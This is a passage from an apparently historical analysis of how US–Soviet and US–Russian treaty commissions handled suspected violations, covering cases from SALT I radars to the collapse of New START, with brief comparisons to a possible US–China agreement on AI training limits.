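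When New START came before the Senate in 2010, some conservatives feared that the Obama administration would use the BCC to limit American missile defences, because the two commissioners could change the Protocol without asking the Senate. Stephen Hadley, formerly President George W. Bush's national security adviser, called this power "troubling" and urged the Senate to forbid its use.

Ford (2010), in *“New START” and Missile Defense*, set out the legal case for concern. The treaty's preamble said that the relationship between offensive and defensive arms would become more important as the two sides cut their offensive forces. A preamble creates no duties, but lawyers use it to interpret the rest of a treaty. They also consider later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and a BCC agreement would presumably qualify. Ford also pointed out that the section defining the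 BCC's powers was in the Protocol, so the commission could change the text that defined its own authority.

The critics feared that the American commissioner would agree to what Russia wanted, even though he could refuse. Ford described conservatives who doubted that officials from a party long hostile to missile defence would resist Russian pressure hard enough. He conceded that similar commissions had been more prone to paralysis than to collusion.

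Under the treaty, the BCC could not change substantive rights or obligations, and its only power over interceptors was to discuss what distinguished them from offensive missiles. The treaty's one operative restriction on missile defence banned putting interceptors into launchers built for offensive missiles, with an exemption for five converted silos in California. A cap on the number of interceptors would have been a new obligation, so it would have needed an amendment. The same reasoning answers Ford's point about the BCC's own powers, because giving the commission authority to impose such a cap would also have affected substantive rights.

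The U.S. State Department made the broader argument in a fact sheet of 11 August 2010. The department said that any amendment negotiated in the BCC would still have to go to the Senate. It also presented the BCC's power to change technical rules as normal practice, citing the JCIC, the INF Treaty's commission, and similar provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention and two other multilateral treaties. Its examples of past JCIC work included notices about rescheduled activities and rules for diplomats meeting inspectors at airports.

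This reply is convincing about formal limits on missile defence. It is less convincing about interpretation, because the two governments themselves judged what was substantive. A commission that could read "directly on" to include a sign next to a hatch could in principle stretch a more important phrase. However, none of the eight agreements it signed between 2012 and 2017 touched missile defence. They dealt with telemetry, seals, measuring devices, radiation detectors and dates.

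### When a technical line became political

In the 1990s, missile defence had already made it harder to treat a rule change as merely technical. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles but allowed defences against the shorter-range "theatre" missiles used in regional wars. A good enough theatre interceptor might also stop a long-range missile, so the two sides needed a way to distinguish permitted defences from restricted ones.

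The SCC had worked on part of this problem before. In 1978, according to Ford, it produced an agreement on what it meant to test a missile "in an ABM mode". Such definitions were routine work for the commissioners.

The later negotiations took three years and needed the involvement of both presidents. At Helsinki in March 1997, Bill Clinton said that telling the two kinds of defence apart had been "a very difficult issue to resolve", in remarks reproduced by the Acronym Institute. He and Boris Yeltsin agreed to preserve the ABM Treaty while leaving both countries free to develop theatre defences. The detailed agreements, negotiated in the SCC, followed that September, together with a memorandum specifying which former Soviet states would succeed to the treaty. The agreements' central rule barred both sides from testing a theatre defence against a missile that flew faster than 5 kilometres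 a second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres.

That rule could be stated in one line, as could a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model. But its figures affected which defences the United States could develop, and endorsing them also meant endorsing the ABM Treaty, which many Republicans in Congress wanted to abandon. Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, and they never came into force. The original treaty still had no agreed dividing line, and each government kept judging its own theatre defences until the United States withdrew in 2002.

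## Raising and settling a suspected violation

Either commissioner could raise a suspicion in the SCC, but the American commissioner first needed the president's approval, which followed a review in Washington that could take more than a year. Between 1973 and 1979, the United States raised eight questions about Soviet compliance with the SALT I agreements, and the Soviets raised six about American compliance.

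### The route from Washington to Geneva

After Senator William Proxmire asked about Soviet compliance, the Defense Department described the review in a January 1976 paper. Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, told the national security adviser that President Ford thought the paper might "answer responsible critics".

Intelligence analysts first compared new information with the terms of the agreements. Only a few officials in each agency saw the results. If the analysts thought the Soviets might have broken a rule, a working group on compliance, set up in early 1973, decided whether there was a real question to ask. The group sent serious matters, and any lesser ones on which its members disagreed, to the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials. The panel could refer a matter to the National Security Council or straight to the president, who decided whether to raise it and whether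 to use the SCC or ordinary diplomatic channels. The American delegates spoke under his instructions. The committees had different names under President Carter, but the steps were much the same.

There were no formal criteria for choosing which suspicions to raise. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would rule out trivial complaints and any that would endanger intelligence sources or take more intelligence effort than they were worth. A query also had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement. Beyond that, he thought the choice was ad hoc and probably ought to be. Graybeal mainly wanted Washington to establish the facts before it accused anyone.

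The review could screen out false alarms. In 1975, officials studied signs that the Soviets might be using something like a laser to blind American satellites, which would have broken the ban on interfering with the other side's sensors. The analysts concluded that large fires along broken gas pipelines had caused them, and the United States did not raise the matter. An accusation would have been embarrassing and might have revealed to the Soviets some of what the satellites could see.

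Once the president had decided to go ahead, the US commissioner put the question to his Soviet counterpart. For the most sensitive questions, the two men met with only their deputies and executive secretaries present, though they still exchanged formal statements. Graybeal said the Soviet commissioner was usually the one who suggested these smaller meetings. He knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had stopped the Americans from making or defending a complaint. He worried that the Soviets would use the exchanges to find out how well American intelligence was working.

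The Soviet commissioner indicated that these questions went to the highest level in Moscow. After he replied, American intelligence kept watching the activity. Washington could then close the question but reserved the right to reopen it if the activity resumed.

The table shows how the eight American questions and the most serious Soviet one ended.

| Raised by | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
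| United States | Extra silos at missile bases | Facts cleared up |
| United States | SA-5 radar tests | Behaviour changed; the two sides later tightened the text |
| United States | New radar on Kamchatka | Text clarified; the radar stayed |
| United States | SS-19 missile | Text too loose; the question moved to the SALT II talks |
| United States | Late dismantling of launchers | Behaviour changed after the Soviets admitted the delay |
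| United States | Inaccurate report on dismantled test launchers | The United States put its objection on record |
| United States | Growing concealment of weapons programmes | Behaviour changed in part |
| United States | Net over a test silo | Behaviour changed; the dispute over the text remained |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over Minuteman silos | Behaviour changed in stages by 1979 |

### Two radars

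The ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving air-defence systems, such as the Soviet SA-5, the ability to counter long-range missiles. It also barred testing those systems "in an ABM mode", but did not define that phrase. In April 1972 the Americans therefore announced that they would count a radar as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements of a target vehicle re-entering the atmosphere. They exempted radars used for safety or measurement at a test range.

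In 1973, American intelligence picked up a signal like that of the SA-5's radar during Soviet missile tests. In April 1974 the signal coincided with missiles re-entering the atmosphere. By early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident that the radar belonged to an SA-5 and was tracking the missiles. The US commissioner raised the matter late in the special session, which ended on 13 February 1975.

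Ford discussed the case with his advisers on 5 March. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, suggested that the radar's operators might simply be switching it on whenever a target passed. William Colby, the director of the CIA, replied that the pattern was more regular than that. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, pointed out that the Soviets might have violated the treaty without violating the American interpretation of it, because the radar could have been there to measure the test.

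The Soviets gave much the same defence when the commission met again that spring. They said they had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for measurement. Buchheim later remarked that they had avoided mentioning the American statement while arguing in terms consistent with it.

By then the activity had stopped. The Americans detected none after late February, within weeks of their complaint. In late April they said they were willing to close the matter, on the assumption that both sides now regarded using an operational air-defence radar in this way as inconsistent with the treaty. The Soviets later said that the issue had been settled, which does not quite amount to accepting that assumption.

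The Soviets most likely stopped because of the complaint, although they might simply have finished their tests. The Americans never established whether the radar had been measuring the tests or gathering data for a future missile defence. The State Department noted that a real upgrade of the SA-5 would have required many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system, which had not occurred.

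The commission used its 1978 agreement to tighten the wording on testing in an ABM mode. In June 1985, twelve years after the first suspicious signals, it added an understanding about operating air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time at a test range. This was apparently the agreement that *Science* reported that August under the headline "Agreement Breathes New Life into SCC", an article cited in the notes to Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*.

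The second radar case went faster. In October 1975 the Soviets installed a new missile-defence radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, where their long-range missiles landed in tests. Outside the permitted defence sites, the ABM Treaty allowed such a radar only at existing test ranges or others the two sides agreed on. During the SALT I talks the Americans had given the Soviets a list of both sides' test ranges that left out Kamchatka, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected it.

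The US commissioner raised the new radar on 8 December, between sessions, and received an answer on 19 December. The Soviets maintained that Kamchatka had already been a test range in 1972. An older missile-defence radar there gave this claim some support. The new radar stayed, but the two sides agreed that the Soviet Union had only two test ranges, Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, and clarified how either side could establish another. The Americans had not thought the radar strategically significant. They wanted to prevent the Soviets from claiming further test ranges, and they seem to have succeeded.

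### The extra silos

In early 1973, the Soviets started building silos of a new design at their missile bases. The Interim Agreement had banned building additional launchers for land-based long-range missiles after 1 July 1972, so the silos would have clearly violated it if they were meant for missiles. Nixon raised the matter with Brezhnev in Washington that June. The Soviets replied that the silos would house launch-control facilities.

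American intelligence came to the same view as building continued, but it could not rule out a later conversion. The silos had quick-opening doors, and the Soviets had not destroyed the old control centres. If they built one new silo for each group of missiles, there would eventually be about 150. Colby spoke of a six-month conversion. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this was disguised cheating. The Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics, which would have been a very expensive disguise.

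In the special session of 1975, the Americans said they would be satisfied if the Soviets destroyed the old control centres and redesigned the doors. The Soviets replied that American satellites could confirm what the silos were for, and a year later they had still not agreed to any visible design change. The United States closed the question in early 1977, after concluding that the silos were in use as launch-control facilities.

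American intelligence therefore did most to clear up the facts. The Soviet explanation was true as far as anyone could tell, but Washington could rely on it only after checking it independently. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank, agreed that the Soviets were unlikely to have risked installing 150 illegal missiles. It also raised the fair question of whether they had dismantled the old control centres, which the State Department's published account did not answer.

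### The SS-19 and the definition the Soviets refused

The Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it did not define "heavy." The Americans had wanted a limit on volume, and the Soviets had refused. The two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. On the last day of the talks, the Americans declared that they would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviets rejected this statement too.

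The Soviets then began replacing the SS-11, a light missile, with the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation put the SS-11's volume at about 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's at about 100. Throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can carry, differed much more. Schlesinger put it at 1,800 pounds for the SS-11 and 7,000 for the SS-19.

The limit on silo dimensions was a weak substitute for a definition. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter. Making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to the volume, making it 15 percent wider adds about 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and doing both adds about 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told Congress in 1972 that a side could not apply the full increase to both dimensions, but Kissinger told Ford that the two governments had never fully settled the point. In any case,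 the Soviets had gained much of the extra missile volume by making better use of the space inside the silo, and Kissinger noted that the United States could do the same with its planned MX missile.

When the Americans objected in early 1975, the Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles. In April the two sides stopped discussing the SS-19 in the SCC because the SALT II negotiators were already working on a definition. Graybeal thought this was sensible, since a government that negotiates the same point in two places is "likely to buy the same horse twice". SALT II separated light from heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, with the SS-19 as the upper limit for light ones, and the Soviets kept the missile.

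The text was too loose to settle the matter, and the American statement could not settle it either because the Soviets had never accepted it. Schlesinger said that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else". He saw an irony in the fact that the United States would break its own statement if it built a missile as large as the SS-19, while the Soviets had broken nothing they had agreed to.

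The problem came up again in 1979, when Senator Glenn said officials had testified that the Soviets had accepted certain American statements about SALT II by staying silent. Graybeal warned the committee that silence did not mean agreement. Senator Jacob Javits suggested that such statements were better used to announce what one's own side intended to do. For example, the United States could say before ratification that it would keep sharing nuclear information with its European allies. If the Soviets ratified anyway, they would have less reason to complain later.

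Schlesinger concluded that future agreements needed more precision. Graybeal agreed that the parties had to define what they were limiting, but he thought exact rules about conduct would invite the other side to design around them. He was glad that SALT I banned "deliberate concealment" without specifying it further. A precise list of the missile-test data the United States needed would also have revealed how it monitored the Soviets.

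The ABM Treaty's general ban on testing other systems "in an ABM mode" gave the Americans grounds to challenge the Soviet SA-5 tests. They had no such grounds against the SS-19 missile, because the SALT I Interim Agreement did not define a "heavy" missile. A US–China agreement would probably need both general and precise wording. It could ban the concealment of data centres in general terms, but it would have to give a figure for any limit on "large" training runs.

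### Late dismantling

Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviets could have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but every launcher beyond 740 had to replace an older one. The SCC's 1974 procedures, reproduced in *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*, set the timetable. The Soviets had to start dismantling the old launcher by the time the new submarine began its sea trials. If the old launcher was on land, they had to finish within four months of that date. For a silo, they had to remove or destroy the doors, the launch tube and other equipment, then leave the hole open for six months, presumably so that satellites could inspect it.

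In 1975, the reporting system gave a more accurate count than American intelligence. The Americans expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the 740 mark, but the Soviets reported 23. The Americans checked and found the Soviet figure correct. The excess was not a violation because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers.

By early 1976, however, the Soviets had failed to finish dismantling 41 of 51 launchers on time. The United States decided to raise the matter in the SCC, but the Soviets admitted the delay there first. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the dismantling was complete. Howard Stoertz, a senior American intelligence officer, told the senators that such an admission must have needed approval from the top Soviet leadership.

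That temporary halt may be the most useful part of the case for someone designing a new commission. It delayed the new submarines the Soviets wanted until they had met the obligation that came with them. The halt took effect only because the Soviets agreed to it.

Graybeal called the delay the only violation he knew of. He said it breached the SCC's procedures but not the Interim Agreement, since he did not believe the Soviets had ever had too many operational launchers. Senator Muskie argued that the procedures spelled out what the agreement required, so missing their deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement. Muskie had a point, because Graybeal himself said the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement.

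It is less clear whether the Soviets met their new deadline. The State Department's 1979 report said they did. Jack Anderson's column, citing CIA documents, put the date at October 1976. In the published hearing, Graybeal replied that they "did eventually get back on schedule", and the next passage is deleted. He also testified that they had kept to the four-month limit since then. The State Department reported some later procedural discrepancies, but said none of the launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

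A smaller dispute concerned launchers at a missile-defence test range. The Soviets had dismantled several in 1972, before the two sides agreed on procedures, and later reported that the work met those procedures. The Americans found that some of it did not. Nobody thought the launchers mattered militarily, and the United States complained mainly to show that it expected accurate reports.

### Concealment by both sides

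Both SALT I agreements banned deliberate concealment, but neither required a side to change its existing construction practices. In 1974 the Americans noticed that the Soviets were using more covers and netting. In the special session they complained about concealment at missile test ranges and at a shipyard that built missile submarines. The Soviets denied that there was an expanding pattern of concealment and pointed out that American shipyards also covered submarines during construction.

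By April 1975, American analysts had concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that the pattern no longer seemed to be expanding. The United States closed the question but kept watching. Some Soviet behaviour simply puzzled American officials. When Colby showed Ford a photograph of a dummy rubber submarine that had bent, Kissinger said he did not know what it violated.

In early 1977 the Americans spotted a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. They argued it could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions. The Soviets maintained that the relevant provisions did not apply, but later removed the net. This allowed them to end the dispute without admitting they were wrong.

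The main Soviet complaint was very similar. Since 1962 the Americans had placed shelters over their Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather out during construction. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet, but those in use from 1973 covered about 2,700. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets objected in 1973 that the shelters hid work from their satellites, and raised the matter in the SCC in January 1975.

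The Americans insisted in Geneva that the shelters were only for protection from the weather. In private, Kissinger told Ford that he was uneasy about them and that "all hell would break loose" if the Soviets had done the same thing. General Brown said that contractors could take the roofs off in daylight and good weather for about $750,000.

Despite the low cost, the dispute dragged on for years. The Americans had offered to modify the shelters, but only as part of a deal that also settled other questions. Graybeal later told the Senate that linking one compliance issue to another was a mistake. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, after both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification. The Soviets said the smaller shelters were still a problem. The Americans stopped using them in May 1979, and SALT II explicitly banned shelters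 that impeded verification.

Graybeal considered the other Soviet questions less serious, and the Americans generally answered them with information. When the Soviets asked about one detail of how the United States had dismantled an unfinished missile-defence site in Montana, the Americans showed them before-and-after photographs, which apparently settled the question. In 1978 the Soviets asked whether new American early-warning radars could support a nationwide missile defence. The Americans gave them technical data on the radars, and the Soviets took note of the answer.

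### The argument over the SCC's record

Buchheim gave the most favourable account in a written answer to the Senate in 1979. He wrote that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had allayed American concerns. Graybeal called the commission an effective forum for raising and resolving questions. In the 1980s he and Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, argued for using it more. Their article *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool* described it as little known, poorly understood and "centrally important to the future of strategic arms control".

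Critics thought the SCC talked while violations continued. The Heritage Foundation had argued in 1978 that SALT I had gaps because the Soviets had refused definitions that would have restricted weapons they were developing. Ten years later the dispute was about the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large early-warning installation in Siberia that the United States had first raised in the SCC in 1983. The Heritage Foundation complained that the State Department had responded only with more attempts at persuasion.

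The evidence for judging this argument has serious gaps. Almost all of it comes from American participants, and Soviet positions appear only in American summaries. The executive branch gave the Senate a top-secret history of each question in July 1979, but the published volume contains only a shorter public report and a hearing with many deletions. The minutes of Ford's meeting have whole pages blacked out. Everard observes in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* that most of the central material has been removed from the surviving record.

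The witnesses also had reasons to be positive. Buchheim served an administration that wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. Kissinger's briefing for the 1975 meeting urged Ford not to let Senator Henry Jackson use claims of violations to destroy the chances of a new agreement. It is somewhat reassuring that officials concluded in private, as they did in public, that there was no proof the Soviets had violated the agreements. But the record covers only what American intelligence found. As Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance specialist, put it, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden" (quoted at the start of *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, another chapter of Everard's thesis).

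Even on the published evidence, Buchheim's summary is too generous. The Soviets did not stop deploying the SS-19, and better information only confirmed how large it was. His claim that none of the questioned practices had affected the strategic balance is also hard to accept for a missile with nearly four times the throw-weight of its predecessor. The Heritage Foundation was probably right that the Soviets had avoided a definition on purpose, since Graybeal himself testified that they had known how big the SS-19 would be. But the missing definition was a failure of the treaty negotiations, and the SCC could not repair it without Soviet consent.

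The critics' charge fits the other cases less well. The SA-5 tests continued for well over a year after the first signals, but they stopped soon after the Americans complained, which was late in that period. The Soviets also removed the net and, after a delay, dismantled the launchers. Podvig and Woolf describe judgments about compliance as almost always a matter of interpretation, and most of these cases were genuinely ambiguous, so it would be wrong to call them all violations that the SCC tolerated.

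The early 1980s are harder to judge because Washington made less use of the commission. According to Everard, the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the SCC in its first term, and public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there more difficult. The commission still produced the 1985 understanding on testing. In September 1986, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 243* (1986) set out how the American side should operate and gave each participating agency a representative on the delegation. The administration evidently still expected to need the commission, despite its criticism of Soviet compliance.

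The SCC seems to have worked well when a government could change its behaviour easily and without admitting guilt. The Soviets could switch off a radar or take down a net, and the Americans could do without their shelters. The SS-19 was the one case where a satisfactory answer would have required a government to give up a weapon it wanted, and the commission made no progress on it.

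## When one side refuses to agree or to meet

Under a joint-agreement rule, the delegations can meet and fail to agree, as they did over the SS-19 missile, or one government can refuse to meet. A mutual veto doesn't give either side the right to refuse a meeting. START and New START explicitly required each side to attend a session the other had requested.

The two governments faced both problems in three later disputes. They argued for six years about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, until Moscow admitted a violation. A dispute over a Russian cruise missile ended with the collapse of the INF Treaty. Under New START, the two sides argued for years about converted American submarines and bombers, and then Russia stopped coming to meetings.

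### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. A radar in that position can warn of an attack, but it cannot track the missiles after they pass it. A radar deep inside the country might be able to track them towards their targets and guide interceptors to them.

In the early 1980s, the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar was not on the Soviet periphery and did not face outward. American officials raised it in the SCC in 1983 and made the charge public in the State Department's compliance report for 1984. The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

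Podvig and Woolf regard the radar as a clear violation with little military importance. They think the Soviets chose the site for convenience and that the radar was unsuited to guiding interceptors. The charge also helped President Reagan answer opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he had just announced. The initiative was a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles, and was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty.

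As they had in the 1970s, the Soviets responded with a complaint of their own, about new American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in it, but the Soviets never managed to trade it off against the American complaint.

In 1987, Moscow let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar would be poor at guiding interceptors. But they said that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. In the SCC, the Soviet representatives eventually had to concede that it was poorly suited to space tracking. The commission helped to discredit the main Soviet justification for the radar, but it couldn't make Moscow do anything about it.

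The Soviets suggested stopping construction or converting the radar to another use. The United States insisted that they dismantle it completely and repeated the charge at the treaty's 1988 review conference. In September 1989, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to dismantle the radar, and the Soviet Union returned to compliance.

Podvig and Woolf give two reasons for this change: the evidence had become too strong to deny, and the Soviet leadership wanted further arms control. American officials had reportedly told the Soviets that it would be hard to conclude START, or get it through the Senate, while the radar stood. The second reason seems to explain the timing better. The radar's location had been obvious since 1983, but by 1989 the INF Treaty was in force and START was well advanced, so Moscow had much more to lose by holding out.

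It probably also helped that the radar was worth less to the Soviets than the SS-19 had been, and that the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute, so there was still a treaty for the Soviet Union to comply with.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's ban on missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres did not cover those launched from ships or aircraft. A side could test such a missile from a fixed launcher on land, but it could not then test or deploy the same missile on a mobile land launcher.

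The United States accused Russia of doing this with a cruise missile called the 9M729. According to the American account, Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from the mobile launcher on which it later deployed it. Russia apparently maintained that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one, so the dispute was about whether the two missiles were the same.

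Podvig and Woolf write that, by all indications, the Americans had convincing evidence that they were. Washington shared the evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. The treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, so American inspectors had no routine way to examine the missile.

American officials raised the matter through diplomatic channels in 2013. In 2014 they made the accusation public, and President Obama wrote to President Putin about it. The Special Verification Commission (SVC) did not meet until November 2016. It met again in December 2017, but neither meeting produced a result.

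Washington was also slow to specify its complaint. It publicly named the missile only in late 2017 and described the suspicious tests only in November 2018. Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that the Russians knew which missile the Americans meant, but the delay allowed Moscow to say that it could not answer an unexplained charge. In the Krasnoyarsk case, by contrast, both sides could see the structure they were discussing.

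Russia made three counter-charges:

- The United States used intermediate-range missiles as targets when it tested its missile defences.
- It used armed drones, which Russia considered equivalent to banned cruise missiles.
- It had installed missile-defence interceptors on land in a launcher, the MK-41, that the US Navy also used for Tomahawk cruise missiles.

The United States denied that any of these violated the treaty. Russia had raised the first two as early as 2000 and 2001, so it had not invented them to deflect attention from the 9M729. The third, like the American complaint, depended on what a piece of equipment could do rather than on what anyone had seen it do.

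The Obama administration said it wanted to bring Russia back into compliance, but it apparently required Russia to admit the violation first, even if Russia called it inadvertent. This was a harder demand than the Americans had made in most SALT I cases, where the Soviets could stop an activity without admitting anything. The Soviets did admit fault over Krasnoyarsk, but only after six years and with START at stake.

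No comparable reward was on offer this time. Some officials in Washington thought no new arms control initiative could win enough support at home until Russia dealt with the missile. But Russia's leaders were unwilling to hold serious talks on further agreements anyway, so the prospect of losing such agreements gave them little reason to compromise. They had also expressed reservations about the INF Treaty itself.

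President Trump's administration was more sceptical of arms control and of this treaty in particular. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach. On 2 February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations, and Russia responded by suspending its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August.

### The complaint about American submarines and bombers

New START limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed. A side could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States converted 56 launch tubes on its Trident submarines, four on each of 14 boats, and 41 B-52H bombers.

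In *New START controversies*, Podvig (2018) wrote that, as he understood it, the Americans had converted the tubes by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. Russia objected that the United States could reverse the conversion, and made the complaint public in February 2018, when it announced that it had met its own treaty limits.

Under the treaty, a side converting a weapon had to do so in such a way "that the other Party can confirm the results of the conversion". Washington argued that the text did not require a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. If a procedure was ambiguous, the side using it had to demonstrate it, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince the other side.

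Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right. He became less sure after a reader pointed him to a passage in the Protocol that allowed several methods of conversion, apparently including removing a gas generator. He still thought Russia had a point, which seems fair, because a right to confirm the results means little if the other side can ignore a refusal to confirm them.

The disagreement affected whether the United States met a central limit of the treaty, 800 launchers and bombers. On 1 March 2023 it had exactly 800 by its own count, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Including the 97 converted tubes and bombers would have brought the total to 897.

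Without an agreement, the Americans continued to leave the weapons out of their count, since each government declared its own totals. Russia could withhold its approval but could not add the weapons to the American total. The lack of agreement favoured the side that had already acted, as with a new non-nuclear weapon under the same treaty.

Russia also complained that the United States had renamed four silos used for training and stopped counting them. The treaty counted "full-scale" training launchers, but Washington said these silos could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed with Washington but thought it should show why it no longer counted silos it had reported under START.

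In 2017 the two governments considered issuing a joint statement recording their disagreement over the conversions, but did not. Podvig thought the only remedy was to get Russia to accept the procedure, perhaps after some changes. In November 2022 the Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the two sides had made some progress but had not settled the matter, according to TASS's *Russia expects US to attempt to organize New START commission's session*.

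This complaint did not by itself end the treaty. In 2018 a senior Russian official said that the two sides could discuss extending New START only once the United States had fully returned to compliance. But in early 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russia accepted the Biden administration's proposal for a five-year extension while the complaint was still open. The Russian government evidently thought then that keeping the treaty mattered more than resolving the dispute.

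### Russia stops meeting

The breakdown began in March 2020, when both sides agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. Four months later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia almost immediately declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. It said that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, which gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The United States replied that Russian inspectors had visas and workable air routes. It also argued that the treaty's exemption clause covered specific problems at specific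 sites and did not allow Russia to exempt every site at once.

The two sides planned to discuss inspections at a BCC session in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December, but Russia called it off shortly beforehand. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible*. Zakharova said that Moscow had made the decision "on the political level" because relations were hostile, and cited American military support for Ukraine.

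She also complained that the Americans had planned to press for inspections instead of discussing Russia's concerns. This is a weak excuse for not attending, because either side could put its own questions on the BCC's agenda. By staying away, Russia also gave up its chance to raise its complaint there about the submarines and bombers.

New START's rules required a session within 45 days of the date proposed if either party asked for one. Counting from 29 November 2022, the deadline was 13 January 2023. Russia refused to reschedule. On 31 January, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections and by failing to meet in time.

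The deadline did not get the Russians to meet, but it made their refusal a violation on a definite date, so the United States did not have to prove anything about Russian motives. Without the deadline, Russia could have kept calling its refusal a postponement.

On 21 February, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The treaty had no provision for suspension (Bugos 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). The Russian Foreign Ministry instead accused the United States of a material breach, citing the conversions among other things, and said circumstances had changed fundamentally since the two countries signed the treaty. The United States rejected these arguments and called the suspension legally invalid.

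Putin stressed that the country was not withdrawing, and the Foreign Ministry said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. This position suited Moscow because it stopped the inspections and data exchanges that exposed Russian forces, while encouraging the United States to stay within limits that Russia still found useful.

In March 2023, the United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC, and Russia promptly rejected it. The United States then withheld its own six-monthly data on its forces, though it voluntarily published its overall totals in May. On 1 June it also stopped sending the treaty's routine notifications about its missiles and launchers. It described withholding the data and notifications as reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

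Russia did not return to compliance. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) said that the BCC had not met in the latest treaty year either. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

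Satellites could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one. Inspectors could no longer choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, as they had been allowed to do for up to ten missiles a year. In December 2024, Russia again promised to respect the limits but declined to discuss American doubts.

The annual exchange of missile-test data also stopped, because the two sides did not agree on how many launches it would cover. The State Department counted Russia's failure to discuss and agree on a number as a violation in itself. This goes further than requiring Russia to attend, since a duty to agree is hard to reconcile with each side's freedom to refuse a particular number.

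Drafters could reduce this problem by carrying over the previous year's number until both sides agreed on a new one. Under that rule, Russia would have had to share data on one launch a year even if the BCC never met. It might well have withheld the data anyway, since it also stopped sending notifications that did not depend on any annual decision. But the rule would at least have kept the exchange going if the two sides had merely failed to agree on a number.

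### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump initially called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump turned the offer down and called for "a new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026).

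At about the same time, negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Russian government confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry took the position that neither side was bound any longer. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia was still observing the limits and would do so only as long as the United States did.

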